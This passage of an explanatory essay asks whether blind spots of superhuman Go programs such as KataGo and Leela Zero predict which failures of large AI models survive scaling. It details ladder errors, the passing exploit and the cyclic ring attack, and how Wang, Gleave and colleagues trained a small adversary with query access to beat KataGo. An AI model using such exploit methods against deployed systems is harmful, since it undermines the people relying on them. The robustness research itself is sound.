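# Do the lasting blind spots of superhuman game AIs predict which failures of large AI models will survive scaling?

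## How Go programs learn and what it means for scale to fix a mistake

Go is an ancient Chinese board game for two players. Computers were bad at it for decades, but in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A year later it beat Ke Jie, then the top Chinese player, by three games to none. Programs have become much stronger since. The best-known program today is KataGo, which is open source. David Wu released it in 2019, and volunteers still help to train it.

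These programs also have blind spots, which are types of situations that a strong program consistently misjudges but weaker players handle easily. Early Go programs misread ladders, long forced chases that beginners learn about in their first weeks, but later programs mostly read them correctly. Cyclic attacks, in which the opponent leads a program to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring, have been much harder to fix. They kept working after more search, more training and a change of network design, and an amateur can learn to use them.

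Large AI models also have odd failures, and people often expect the next, larger model to fix them. What determines whether scaling removes a blind spot? And does the answer from Go and other games predict which failures of large language models will survive further scaling?

### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 lines by 19 in the full game. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board.

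In this corner of a board, X is Black and O is White:

```
    C  D  E
6   .  .  .
5   .  .  .
4   X  O  X
3   .  X  .
```

The white stone on D4 started with four liberties. Black has filled three of them and can capture the stone by playing on the last, D5. If it is White's turn, White can play D5 first, which gives the two white stones three shared liberties at C5, E5 and D6. Running might not save them if Black already had a stone on C5, because they would then have only two liberties. Black would fill one, White would have to run again, and this chase, called a ladder, can cross the whole board.

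Some groups are permanently safe from capture. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stone without any liberty, unless the move captures something. If a white group encloses a single empty point, called an eye, Black can fill every outside liberty and then legally play inside the eye, because that last stone captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, Black can't do this, because a stone played in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. A group with two eyes is therefore alive, while one that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The exception is when the stones surrounding it are also short of liberties. The two sides then race to fill each other's liberties, and whoever finishes first makes the capture. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive and who will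 win such races.

Black might capture a single stone with a move that lets White capture straight back, and the two could repeat this forever, so most rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In modern play, White gets about 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second.

### How the programs train

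KataGo learns in the style of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from the rules alone and used no human games. It learns by self-play, that is, from games against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe its neural network as having two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. (People often speak of a policy network and a value network, but in KataGo they are two ends of the same one.) Training goes round a loop:

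1. The network looks at the current position and produces its move probabilities and its win estimate.
2. A tree search explores continuations, one new position at a time. From the current position it walks down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest score Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average win estimate found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. So the search favours moves that have gone well, moves the policy likes, and moves it has hardly tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into every position along the path.
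3. After a set number of visits the program picks a move, usually one with many visits. It then does the same for the other colour, until the game is over.
4. Training adjusts the network. The policy shifts towards the share of visits that each move received, and the value shifts towards the actual result of the game. The next games use the adjusted network.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 5%, but the positions after B keep getting better evaluations than expected. After 800 visits, B might have 500 of them. Training then pushes the policy's probability for B from 5% towards 62%. Next time, the search starts with B near the top and can use its visits to look further ahead. The search improves on the network, the network learns to imitate the search, and this repeats over millions of games.

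The loop corrects an error only if self-play reaches a position where the error matters and the search or the result then exposes it. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, its opponent may never attack the group, because the opponent is the same network and makes the same mistake. The group then survives, and the final result confirms the wrong estimate. Wang and colleagues show that real programs fall far short of the unexploitable strategy that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to.

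### Parameters, training and search

"Scale" can mean three quite different things for a program like this.

One measure of scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. KataGo's developers label the size of each network by its blocks (stacked layers) and channels (how much each layer carries). In 2022 the main network had 40 blocks and 256 channels, and a larger one had 60 blocks and 320 channels. The network that overtook both in 2023 had only 18 blocks, of a new design, and 384 channels. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was stronger for the same computation per move. So newer KataGo networks have not always been bigger.

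Another is the amount of training, which these papers measure in V100 GPU-days. One GPU-day is a day of computation on one V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an early KataGo run that used at most 28 of these chips for 19 days. The run reached the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Later KataGo networks had far more training. Tseng and colleagues estimate 21,681 GPU-days for the network of June 2022 and 41,511 for the one of May 2024.

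The last is search during play, measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before a move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits and use between 512 and 65,536 in most of their experiments. Wang and colleagues used up to ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Search corrects a misjudgement only for the current move, because the network doesn't change unless it is later trained on the game.

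Training a program for longer is also different from changing what it trains on. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from positions taken from known attacks. This is adversarial training, a targeted repair, so when a later KataGo handles such positions better, we can't assume the extra GPU-days are the reason.

### How strong "superhuman" is

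ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after only 513 GPU-days of training. KataGo's 2022 network is strong even without search. Wang and colleagues rate it in one place as competitive with top professionals and in another as comparable to a top-100 European player. Those are different levels, but either is remarkable for a program that chooses its moves without looking ahead.

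A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of the gap between KataGo and the best human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He put down two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo got only half a point in compensation. In an interview with Lantz for *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse values that head start at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

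KataGo was not at full strength. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that it ran on four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card, and had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period. The rules also made KataGo stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse says the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap, which he thinks probably helps to explain the margin in the last game. In the first game, according to the IT之家 report, estimates gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start, but the figure began to fall after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102.

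Still, hardware doesn't fully explain Shin's result. Four such cards probably allow thousands of visits in 20 seconds, far above the superhuman threshold. The result is also unusual for this handicap. According to Morse, FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, wins around 90% of casual online games in which it gives professionals two stones.

So KataGo is much better than the best human, by something like two stones under these limits. It is not perfect, but Morse guesses that a perfect player would beat it by less than one full stone (about 14 points). By Morse's account, Shin won by playing good Go and keeping the game simple, not by exploiting a blind spot. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, used the cyclic attack against a KataGo bot and won even after giving it nine stones. Since the best player in the world needs two stones from KataGo to win by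 ordinary means, it is hard to attribute Pelrine's win to a general lack of strength in the bot.

### When a blind spot counts as gone

One way to check is to count errors in ordinary play, against normal opponents or against the program itself. This is useful for measuring general quality. *Analysing KataGo* (2024), for example, pitted the program against an exact solver, which never makes a mistake, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. But counting errors is a weak test for blind spots, because ordinary play can miss them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

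A stricter check is to keep a known attack fixed and measure how often it still wins. The adversary is a program trained to exploit a particular opponent, called the victim. If the victim's developers train it on the attack and the adversary stops winning, they have fixed something, but the victim may still lose to other versions of the attack.

The ideal measure is the victim's exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent can score against it than the same opponent would score against perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players swap colours, perfect play averages 0.5. An opponent that wins 97% of its games then shows an exploitability of at least 0.47, since a better attacker might exist. Go has around 10^172 possible states, so no one can compute the best response to KataGo. A practical substitute is to retrain the attacker against the repaired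 program and record how much computation it takes to win again.

These measures can give very different results for the same program. Suppose a program falls for 1,000 variants of one trap. None of them turns up in 10,000 ordinary games, so the count of ordinary errors is zero. An attacker uses 2,000 GPU-days to find one variant and wins 97% of the time with it. The developers train on that variant until the attack never wins, so the fixed attack's success rate also falls to zero. But the other 999 variants still work, and a new attacker starting from scratch will need roughly the same 2,000 GPU-days to find one. The old attacker, who only has to change the trap a little, may need far less.

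Something like this happened with KataGo. After the developers added positions from the cyclic attack to its training, the original adversary won less often, and eventually won 0 of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued this work with later networks. The table gives their compute estimates, with every victim playing at 4,096 visits.

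| KataGo network | Its training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's cost as a share | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |

(Wang and colleagues give 14% for the June 2022 network, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's own training.)

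KataGo's training nearly doubled over these two years, while the compute used for the attack rose by about 65%. This comparison is rough because the win rates differ from row to row, and the drop from 97% suggests that the defence did make attacks harder. But the adversary's figures include the training of the older adversaries it was built on. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only about 300 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network three times in four. There may also be attacks that need less compute than the ones researchers happened to find.

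Morse is less impressed, and told Lantz that the obvious cyclic attacks no longer work on KataGo and that the developers would soon fix any new weakness by training on it. He is probably right about fixed attacks. The table stops in May 2024, and KataGo may have become harder to attack since then. But new attacks could keep appearing even if the developers can patch each one, and Morse himself believes that many more exist.

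Tseng and colleagues make these ideas more precise with three definitions of robustness. A system has *human robustness* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. Whether a system meets this definition depends heavily on the set of opponents considered. If the set includes only ordinary opponents, the definition covers only the errors in ordinary play that a person would avoid. If it includes only one frozen adversary, the definition becomes a fixed-attack test. Tseng and colleagues include every opponent that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and query access to the victim's network, and none of the defended programs they studied meets that standard.

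*Training-compute robustness* measures how much computation an adaptive attacker needs for training. For a victim with a fixed amount of computation per move, the p-level is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at least a fraction 1 − p of the time while using no more computation per move. At the 50% level, this is at most the computation used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against the original. An attack that takes 9% or 13% as much training computation is therefore well below that limit.

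*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more computation to search each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program's win rate rises with extra visits when it plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The win rate rose slowly against the original cyclic adversary. The June 2022 network lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits and still lost 72% at ten million, some 2,400 times as many.

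## Ladders: a blind spot that mostly faded

Take the earlier corner position with the extra black stone on C5, and suppose that White runs to D5 anyway. The two white stones then have liberties at D6 and E5, and Black has to fill the right one. If Black plays E5, White runs to D6, gets three liberties and escapes. If Black plays D6, White's only way out is E5, where the same choice comes up again one step further on. Black plays F5, White E6, Black E7, White F6 and Black G6:

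```
    C  D  E  F  G  H
8   .  .  .  .  .  .
7   .  .  X  .  .  .
6   .  X  O  O  X  .
5   X  O  O  X  .  .
4   X  O  X  .  .  .
3   .  X  .  .  .  .
```

White has one liberty left, at F7, and the staircase continues up and to the right. If nothing is in the way, it ends in the far corner, where Black's 29th move (the 58th of the chase) captures 30 white stones.

If White has an extra stone on Q16, twelve lines across and twelve lines up from D4, the first 44 moves are exactly the same. But White's next move, P16, connects to the extra stone, which players call a ladder breaker, and the group now has three liberties. Black's position is then terrible, because the black stones along the staircase don't connect to each other and have only two liberties each. A white stone on D7, for example, would threaten to capture both D6 and E7, and Black could save only one.

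So it is a serious mistake to start a broken ladder or to run from a working one. People quickly learn to tell the difference, because the moves repeat and they only have to follow the diagonal across the board to see what stones are there. Strong players rarely play a ladder out, but ladders still affect their games. Mike Novack, a commenter in the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, points out that a ladder that might start later already makes moves along its path more valuable.

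### Why ladders are hard for a program

Most Go networks are convolutional, so each layer calculates a value for every point from that point and its close neighbours. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a design for KataGo in which most blocks contain two layers that each look one line further, so information travels about two lines per block. Before its final layers, a five-block network can carry information only about ten lines, which is less than the distance from D4 to Q16.

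Most distant stones have no effect on a local fight. A ten-block network can cover the whole board, but it still has to learn that a distant stone across empty space matters when it is on the ladder's diagonal.

Search could make up for this by playing the ladder out. The trouble, as Facebook AI (2019) explained when it released its retrained ELF OpenGo, is that a long sequence can be improbable even when every move in it is probable. Suppose the network gives each correct ladder move probability p, and the search picks moves in proportion to these probabilities. Then roughly p^d of the search reaches depth d. For a depth of 20 moves:

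- If p = 0.5, the share is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A search of 1,600 visits will almost certainly never get there.
- If p = 0.95, the share is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Some 570 of the 1,600 visits get there.

Extra search helps very little in the first case. The search reaches a depth of about log N / log(1/p), where N is the number of visits. With p = 0.5, it reaches between 10 and 11 moves with 1,600 visits and between 12 and 13 with 6,400, so quadrupling the search adds only two moves. Raising p through training helps much more. At p = 0.95, about 5% of the search would follow the full 58-move ladder.

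This is a simplification. Real search also uses its win estimates, so it can give more visits to a ladder that looks promising or drop one that looks bad. The network may also predict the result correctly before the ladder ends, so the search doesn't have to reach the end. But even with a perfect policy, search needs at least 20 visits to look 20 moves ahead.

The search also can't reuse the result of a ladder it has already read. A person remembers the result until someone plays a stone that could change it, but the program has to work out the same ladder again in each line of play that contains it, and many of those lines get only a few visits.

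All of this makes ladders slow to learn by self-play. The policy learns from the search, but the search can't finish a long ladder until the policy is already good at ladder moves. Facebook AI thinks ELF OpenGo probably learned ladders by brute force, needing more training for each increase in ladder length.

### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned without human games, received only the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a three-day training run of 4.9 million games. After 19 hours the program showed a grasp of the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only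 "much later in training".

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence because it tested ladders directly. The team collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, where an early version of their program had played. They took the decisive position from each game, added its rotations and reflections, and measured how often the network chose a wrong move at different points in its training.

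The network's ladder play improved unevenly over 1.5 million training steps. The developers cut the learning rate (how much each step changes the network) to a tenth of its previous value one-third of the way through training, and again at two-thirds. Ladder play generally improved while the rate stayed fixed, got worse after each cut, and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts (roughly the same as visits) also generally helped. But mistakes remained late in training, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the network never fully mastered ladders. They suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to the problem and memorise specific situations instead.

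These positions came from games in which a ladder mattered, so the results don't measure how often ELF OpenGo made these mistakes in ordinary play. It was clearly superhuman despite them. An early version won 20 games against professionals, searching about 80,000 rollouts per move. Its estimated chance of winning still dropped suddenly in some of those games, when the professionals took leads they couldn't keep. Tian and colleagues attribute such drops to weaknesses that include ladders.

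The retrained network was better in at least one case. In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a strong amateur who posts as Uberdude tried both versions on a position from a professional game. The first version favoured running from a ladder that worked. The second mostly didn't after a few thousand playouts (another word for rollouts), although it briefly favoured the mistake earlier in the search. Both networks had 20 blocks and the second was only slightly wider, so the improvement probably came more from training than from size, though this is only one position.

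### Seven generations of Leela Zero

Leela Zero was a volunteer project that copied AlphaGo Zero's method and moved to larger networks as training went on. Its old networks remained available, so people could test different generations on the same ladder. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Australian amateur xela did this with seven networks, using 2,000 playouts per test.

The two main positions had almost the same stones in the lower left, where White could start a ladder against a black stone. The ladder worked in one position, but black stones in the upper right broke it in the other, so starting it there was a mistake. The table shows the probability that each network's policy gave to starting the ladder, and what happened after search in the position where the ladder was broken.

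| Network | Blocks | Policy, working ladder | Policy, broken ladder | Playouts spent on the broken ladder | Choice when the ladder was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ-45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | Another move |
| LZ-57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | Another move |
| LZ-91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | Another move |
| LZ-116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | The ladder (mistake) |
| LZ-157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | The ladder (mistake) |
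| LZ-173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | The ladder (mistake) |
| LZ-258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | Another move |

The first six policies gave almost the same probability in both positions, so the ladder breaker barely affected them. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions before searching.

The small networks still avoided the broken ladder, mostly because they read it out. LZ-57 needed a little over 500 playouts to find that another move was better. The middle three networks were much stronger players, but they stopped reading too early. After White started the broken ladder, LZ-116 gave only 6% to Black running, which was the correct reply. The search spent 34 playouts on it, got a few steps into the ladder, estimated White's chances at 79%, and turned to other moves. So the policy had become concentrated enough on a few moves to cut the search short, but it wasn't yet accurate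 enough to favor the right one. Someone who had tested only the networks up to LZ-173 could easily have concluded that scale was making the problem worse.

LZ-45 made the opposite mistake and missed the ladder that worked, although it had trained on about 1.5 million games and could challenge good amateurs. It still missed the ladder with a million playouts, of which 967,909 went to a worse move and only 13,831 to the ladder. LZ-91 chose the working ladder, but near the end of the chase, one move before White's winning reply, it still estimated Black's chance of winning at 69%. Once White played that reply, the estimate jumped to 100% for White.

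Uberdude remembered that Leela Zero networks from around LZ-157 tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they didn't. This fits the table. A network that can't detect the breaker can still learn a default answer that is right much of the time.

This comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training, because the later networks were both larger and better trained. Wu also notes that Leela Zero trained at various points on games from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, so its improvement didn't come only from its own self-play. The test used a single pair of positions, and xela wanted to see many more.

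A later network, LZ-266, soon failed a harder test. Another forum member, ez4u, started from the working ladder and let White begin it. Black then played a ladder breaker in the upper right that was also part of a local fight. White needed to deal with the ladder, but even after 1.3 million playouts LZ-266 preferred a local reply that left it broken. Only three of those playouts examined Black's escape. When ez4u played the escaping move by hand, White's estimated chances fell within about 2,000 playouts. A 15-block KataGo network handled the position in 252 playouts.

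So the search could solve the problem once someone directed it to the right move, but it almost never explored that move on its own because the policy gave the move so little probability. This is the p^d problem at the first step.

### How the largest Leela Zero network detects a breaker

LZ-258 might have got its good result by learning only that a black stone in the upper right is bad for ladders, without checking whether the stone was in the way. Uberdude suggested moving the stone one point at a time to see when the network's evaluation changed.

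Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) gives a partial answer. Du studied a 40-block Leela Zero network without any search and built 50 pairs of boards. Each pair showed the start of a ladder, once with a breaker and once without, and the ladder's position, its length and the breaker's position could all vary. Without a breaker, the policy gave the move that continued the ladder an average probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, this fell to 3.4%. (These are geometric means, because Du averaged the logarithms.)

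Memorised positions alone can't easily explain that. But comparing boards with and without a breaker doesn't show how well the network distinguishes a stone on the ladder's path from one right next to it, which is what Uberdude's test would have measured. The ladders were also mostly simple.

Du's team then looked for the part of the network that carried this information. Each layer produces 256 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The team ran the network on a board without a breaker but replaced some of these numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker. If the policy then treated the ladder as broken, the copied numbers must have carried the information.

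Channel 118 mattered far more than any other. Replacing it in only the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect. Du measured the effect on the logarithm of the probability, so this corresponds to a fall in the probability from about 40% to about 6%. The rest of the network uses the signal in complicated ways, and the team gave up on tracing the full mechanism through all 10,240 combinations of layer and channel. But the signal appears about as early as it can, given how slowly information travels between distant points.

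So Leela Zero did learn something like a ladder detector, and Tian and colleagues' suspicion that networks just memorise ladders looks too pessimistic for this larger network. Its knowledge of ladders is still odd, because it uses separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, whereas a person who understands ladders in one direction doesn't have to relearn them for the others. The network handles all four directions about equally well, but channel 118 represents the result for only one of them.

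### What KataGo's developer supplied

Today's KataGo reads most ladders correctly, but its network doesn't have to discover them from the stones alone. Hand-written code works out simple ladders and gives the network the answers, so KataGo's success doesn't show that scale fixed the problem.

Wu lists 18 yes-or-no inputs for each point on the board. Three mark stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. Three more mark stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one or two turns ago, and another marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Du studied Leela Zero instead because a network that is given this ladder information has little need to learn to detect ladders itself.

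The original AlphaGo already took liberties and the result of a ladder search as inputs, according to its paper, which a commenter quotes in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. AlphaGo Zero removed these inputs, and ladders became a known weakness of the programs that copied it.

Wu tested how much the Go-specific inputs helped by training KataGo for about two days without them. That version reached 1168 Elo, compared with 1329 for the normal version, so the normal version would score about 72% against it. Training without the inputs took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. But Wu removed the ladder inputs together with the liberty counts, a few other inputs and two small rules about passing, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from ladders. The experiment also measured general strength, and a strong program can still misread ladders. ELF OpenGo, for example,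 was strong but misread them.

A program that is given the outcome of each ladder is more likely to miss the rare positions where playing out a broken one helps, because it searches those moves less. Lee Sedol once famously played out a broken ladder on purpose and profited from it. In such positions, the forcing moves of the chase help kill a group on the other side of the board. Ordinary ladders are far more common, so supplying the outcome is probably still worthwhile.

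The inputs haven't removed every ladder error either. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, December 2021) reported a position in which the top-rated 40-block KataGo network chose a losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. The move depended on a ladder that didn't work. The last network from KataGo's previous training run, which was the same size, had no trouble with the position. sunshower had first noticed the error around June, and further training since then hadn't fixed it.

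Wu replied that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, and that this was not exactly a blind spot. That seems right, since a blind spot is a whole class of situations that weaker players handle easily, and this was one difficult position. The ladder inputs may not have helped much here because they cover only chases in which every attacking move threatens an immediate capture. Still, the case shows that more training can make a program worse at a particular ladder. Wu also said he would see whether the position could be a useful training sample. Training on it would be a targeted repair.

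ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are the fairer tests of scale because neither network received ladder results as inputs. In both programs, training and search together removed many ladder errors, but not all. Leela Zero's largest networks could judge simple ladders without search, though they also had more parameters, and the available tests don't show which change mattered most. KataGo is more reliable, but it received ladder results as inputs from the beginning, so its results don't show whether far more training would have removed the errors that remained in the other two.

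### Counting liberties on large groups

Networks given only the positions of the stones have another weakness that looks related. They can count the liberties of small groups but often get the number wrong for large, sprawling ones. As a result, a program can fail to detect that a large group is about to run out of liberties, even though a person could simply count them.

Counting a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones, is awkward for a convolutional network because the information is spread along the whole group. The network has to identify which stones are connected, add up the empty points around them, and count each point only once even if it touches several stones. Each step is harder when the group winds across half the board, and search helps only if it explores the moves that fill the liberties.

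Ladders are difficult because the network has trouble with the distant stone. The groups are small at the start of a ladder, and the network can count their liberties well enough. Giving it liberty counts therefore does little for its ladder reading, though this seems to fix most of the ordinary errors about large groups that are short of liberties. As with ladders, engineers supplied the missing information directly, so KataGo's improvement over Leela Zero on these groups is not good evidence that scale fixes such errors.

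The repair is also limited, because KataGo's inputs distinguish one, two and three liberties but are the same for any group with four or more. If two large groups are racing to capture each other with seven liberties against six, the network still has to count the liberties itself.

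## The cyclic attack: how it works and why programs misread it

Large groups give Go programs much more trouble when they form a closed ring. Here is a small example, with Black as X and White as O:

```
    C  D  E  F  G  H  J  K
9   .  O  O  O  O  O  .  .
8   O  X  X  X  X  X  O  .
7   O  X  O  O  O  X  O  .
6   O  X  O  .  O  X  .  O
5   O  X  O  O  .  X  O  .
4   O  X  X  X  X  X  O  .
3   .  O  O  O  O  O  .  .
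```

The ring of 16 black stones has only two liberties, G5 and J6. If the white stones around the outside are safe, Black can't save the ring even by moving first. Whichever liberty Black fills, White plays at the other and captures the ring. The white stones inside have an eye at F6, so Black can't capture them in time.

This is easy for a person to read, but KataGo often builds such rings and fails to save them from capture, even with enough search to be superhuman. Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness when they trained a program to beat KataGo by any legal means, and the program found the attack.

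### Training a program to beat one opponent

The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, because the goal was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary had no access to the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, as anyone with a copy of a Go program can.

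The adversary's network was much smaller than the KataGo network it eventually beat, with 6 blocks and 96 channels compared with 40 and 256. It started from random weights, which Wang and colleagues thought would encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player.

The attack also required a change to the search. In self-play, the search uses one network for both sides and models the opponent as choosing good replies, so most traps look useless. Suppose a trap works unless the victim finds one particular reply, which the victim's policy plays 2% of the time. An ordinary search that reaches this reply will put most of its visits there and rate the trap poorly. The adversary's search instead samples the victim's moves from the victim's own policy. About 98% of its visits then lead to positions where the trap worked, so the adversary learns to set it.

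This method treats the victim as if it played without search, but most of the opponents that matter do search. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search each time it is the victim's turn, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler version, and the adversary sometimes lost games because of it. In four of ten losses they examined, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't. In some of these cases, its search had wrongly predicted that the victim wouldn't defend.

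Finally, the adversary trained on a curriculum, starting against early, weak versions of KataGo and moving to the next one when it won more than half its games. This was necessary because a network with random weights loses nearly every game against full-strength KataGo, so it learns very little from the results. The adversary could also learn something from games it lost, because KataGo's training method teaches the network to predict other outcomes besides the winner, such as who will own each point at the end.

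### The passing exploit

The first adversary played only against victims without search during training. This training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo's training. The adversary beat KataGo's June 2022 network in 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones in KataGo's area. Then it passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. But the match used computer rules, which remove stones only if they are provably dead. They also count an empty region as a player's territory only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's territory did not count, and the adversary won.

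In these games, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99.5% and its lead at about 135 points after its last move, when it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since it works only under scoring rules that people don't use. The exploit would be useless in a game between people, but KataGo did lose the game it had trained for, because it receives the rules as an input and this rule set was the most common one in its training.

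The exploit was still fairly shallow. It failed once KataGo used 32 visits, and a hand-written patch stopped it completely. The patch forbids passing while KataGo has any legal move outside territory that is already permanently safe. The adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. (The patch also created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses their stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the ordinary one.)

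### How the cyclic attack developed

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against patched victims. The new curriculum started with a six-block KataGo network and went through ten later networks, all without search. They then kept the June 2022 network as the victim and roughly doubled its search at each stage, up to 131,072 visits.

Early in training, before it found the cyclic attack, the adversary won by capturing groups in ways that followed no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently led the victim into making one large group with few liberties. It also left many single stones around that group for the victim to capture, and the victim often failed to detect that its own group was about to be captured. The group was sometimes a ring but usually wasn't. This method beat victims that played without search but almost never worked against victims that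 searched with 4,096 visits.

From about 270 million training steps, most of the adversary's wins came from rings. In the early rings, only a few moves separated the victim's last chance to prevent the capture from the capture itself, so a victim that used search could find the danger. Later rings put more moves between the two, and at nearly 500 million steps the adversary began to win consistently against a victim using 4,096 visits.

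The six-block network, the weakest victim, lost less often to the 220-million-step method than to the earlier attacks. It played more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Wang and colleagues don't think it was any better at recognizing the danger. So a stronger program can be easier to exploit because it more often ignores moves that it evaluates as harmless.

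The final adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched June 2022 network playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched network at 4,096 visits, so it was not just exploiting a side effect of the patch.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo, but it played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Most of the computation went to the victims' searches late in the curriculum. A version trained for 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6% of the KataGo estimate, already won 94% of its games against the patched network at 4,096 visits. This is a lot of computation for a hobbyist but not for a research group, and only the first person to find the attack has to do the training.

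### One game from the inner group to the capture

In *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine comments on a game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. Pelrine thinks a strong human would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary started to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played near the edge, on the second and third lines, which let KataGo take the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped the adversary later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could safely ignore several moves there.

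The adversary began using the "dead" stones at move 74. Over more than 100 moves it surrounded the black stones in the upper left, and KataGo connected those stones into a ring around the square. The position now had three layers, as in the small example above, with white stones inside the black ring and more white stones outside it.

KataGo's last chance came at move 189. A simple move would have saved the ring and kept a huge lead, and Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

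In a typical game of this kind, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. It often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the ring has become impossible to save.

The estimate can fall more than once. Another game on the same page had a fight in which the players kept recapturing single stones. With 4,096 visits, KataGo put its chance of winning at 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The estimate probably swung because the search reached the capture on some turns and missed it on others, while the network kept rating the ring as safe.

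### A weak player with one very good attack

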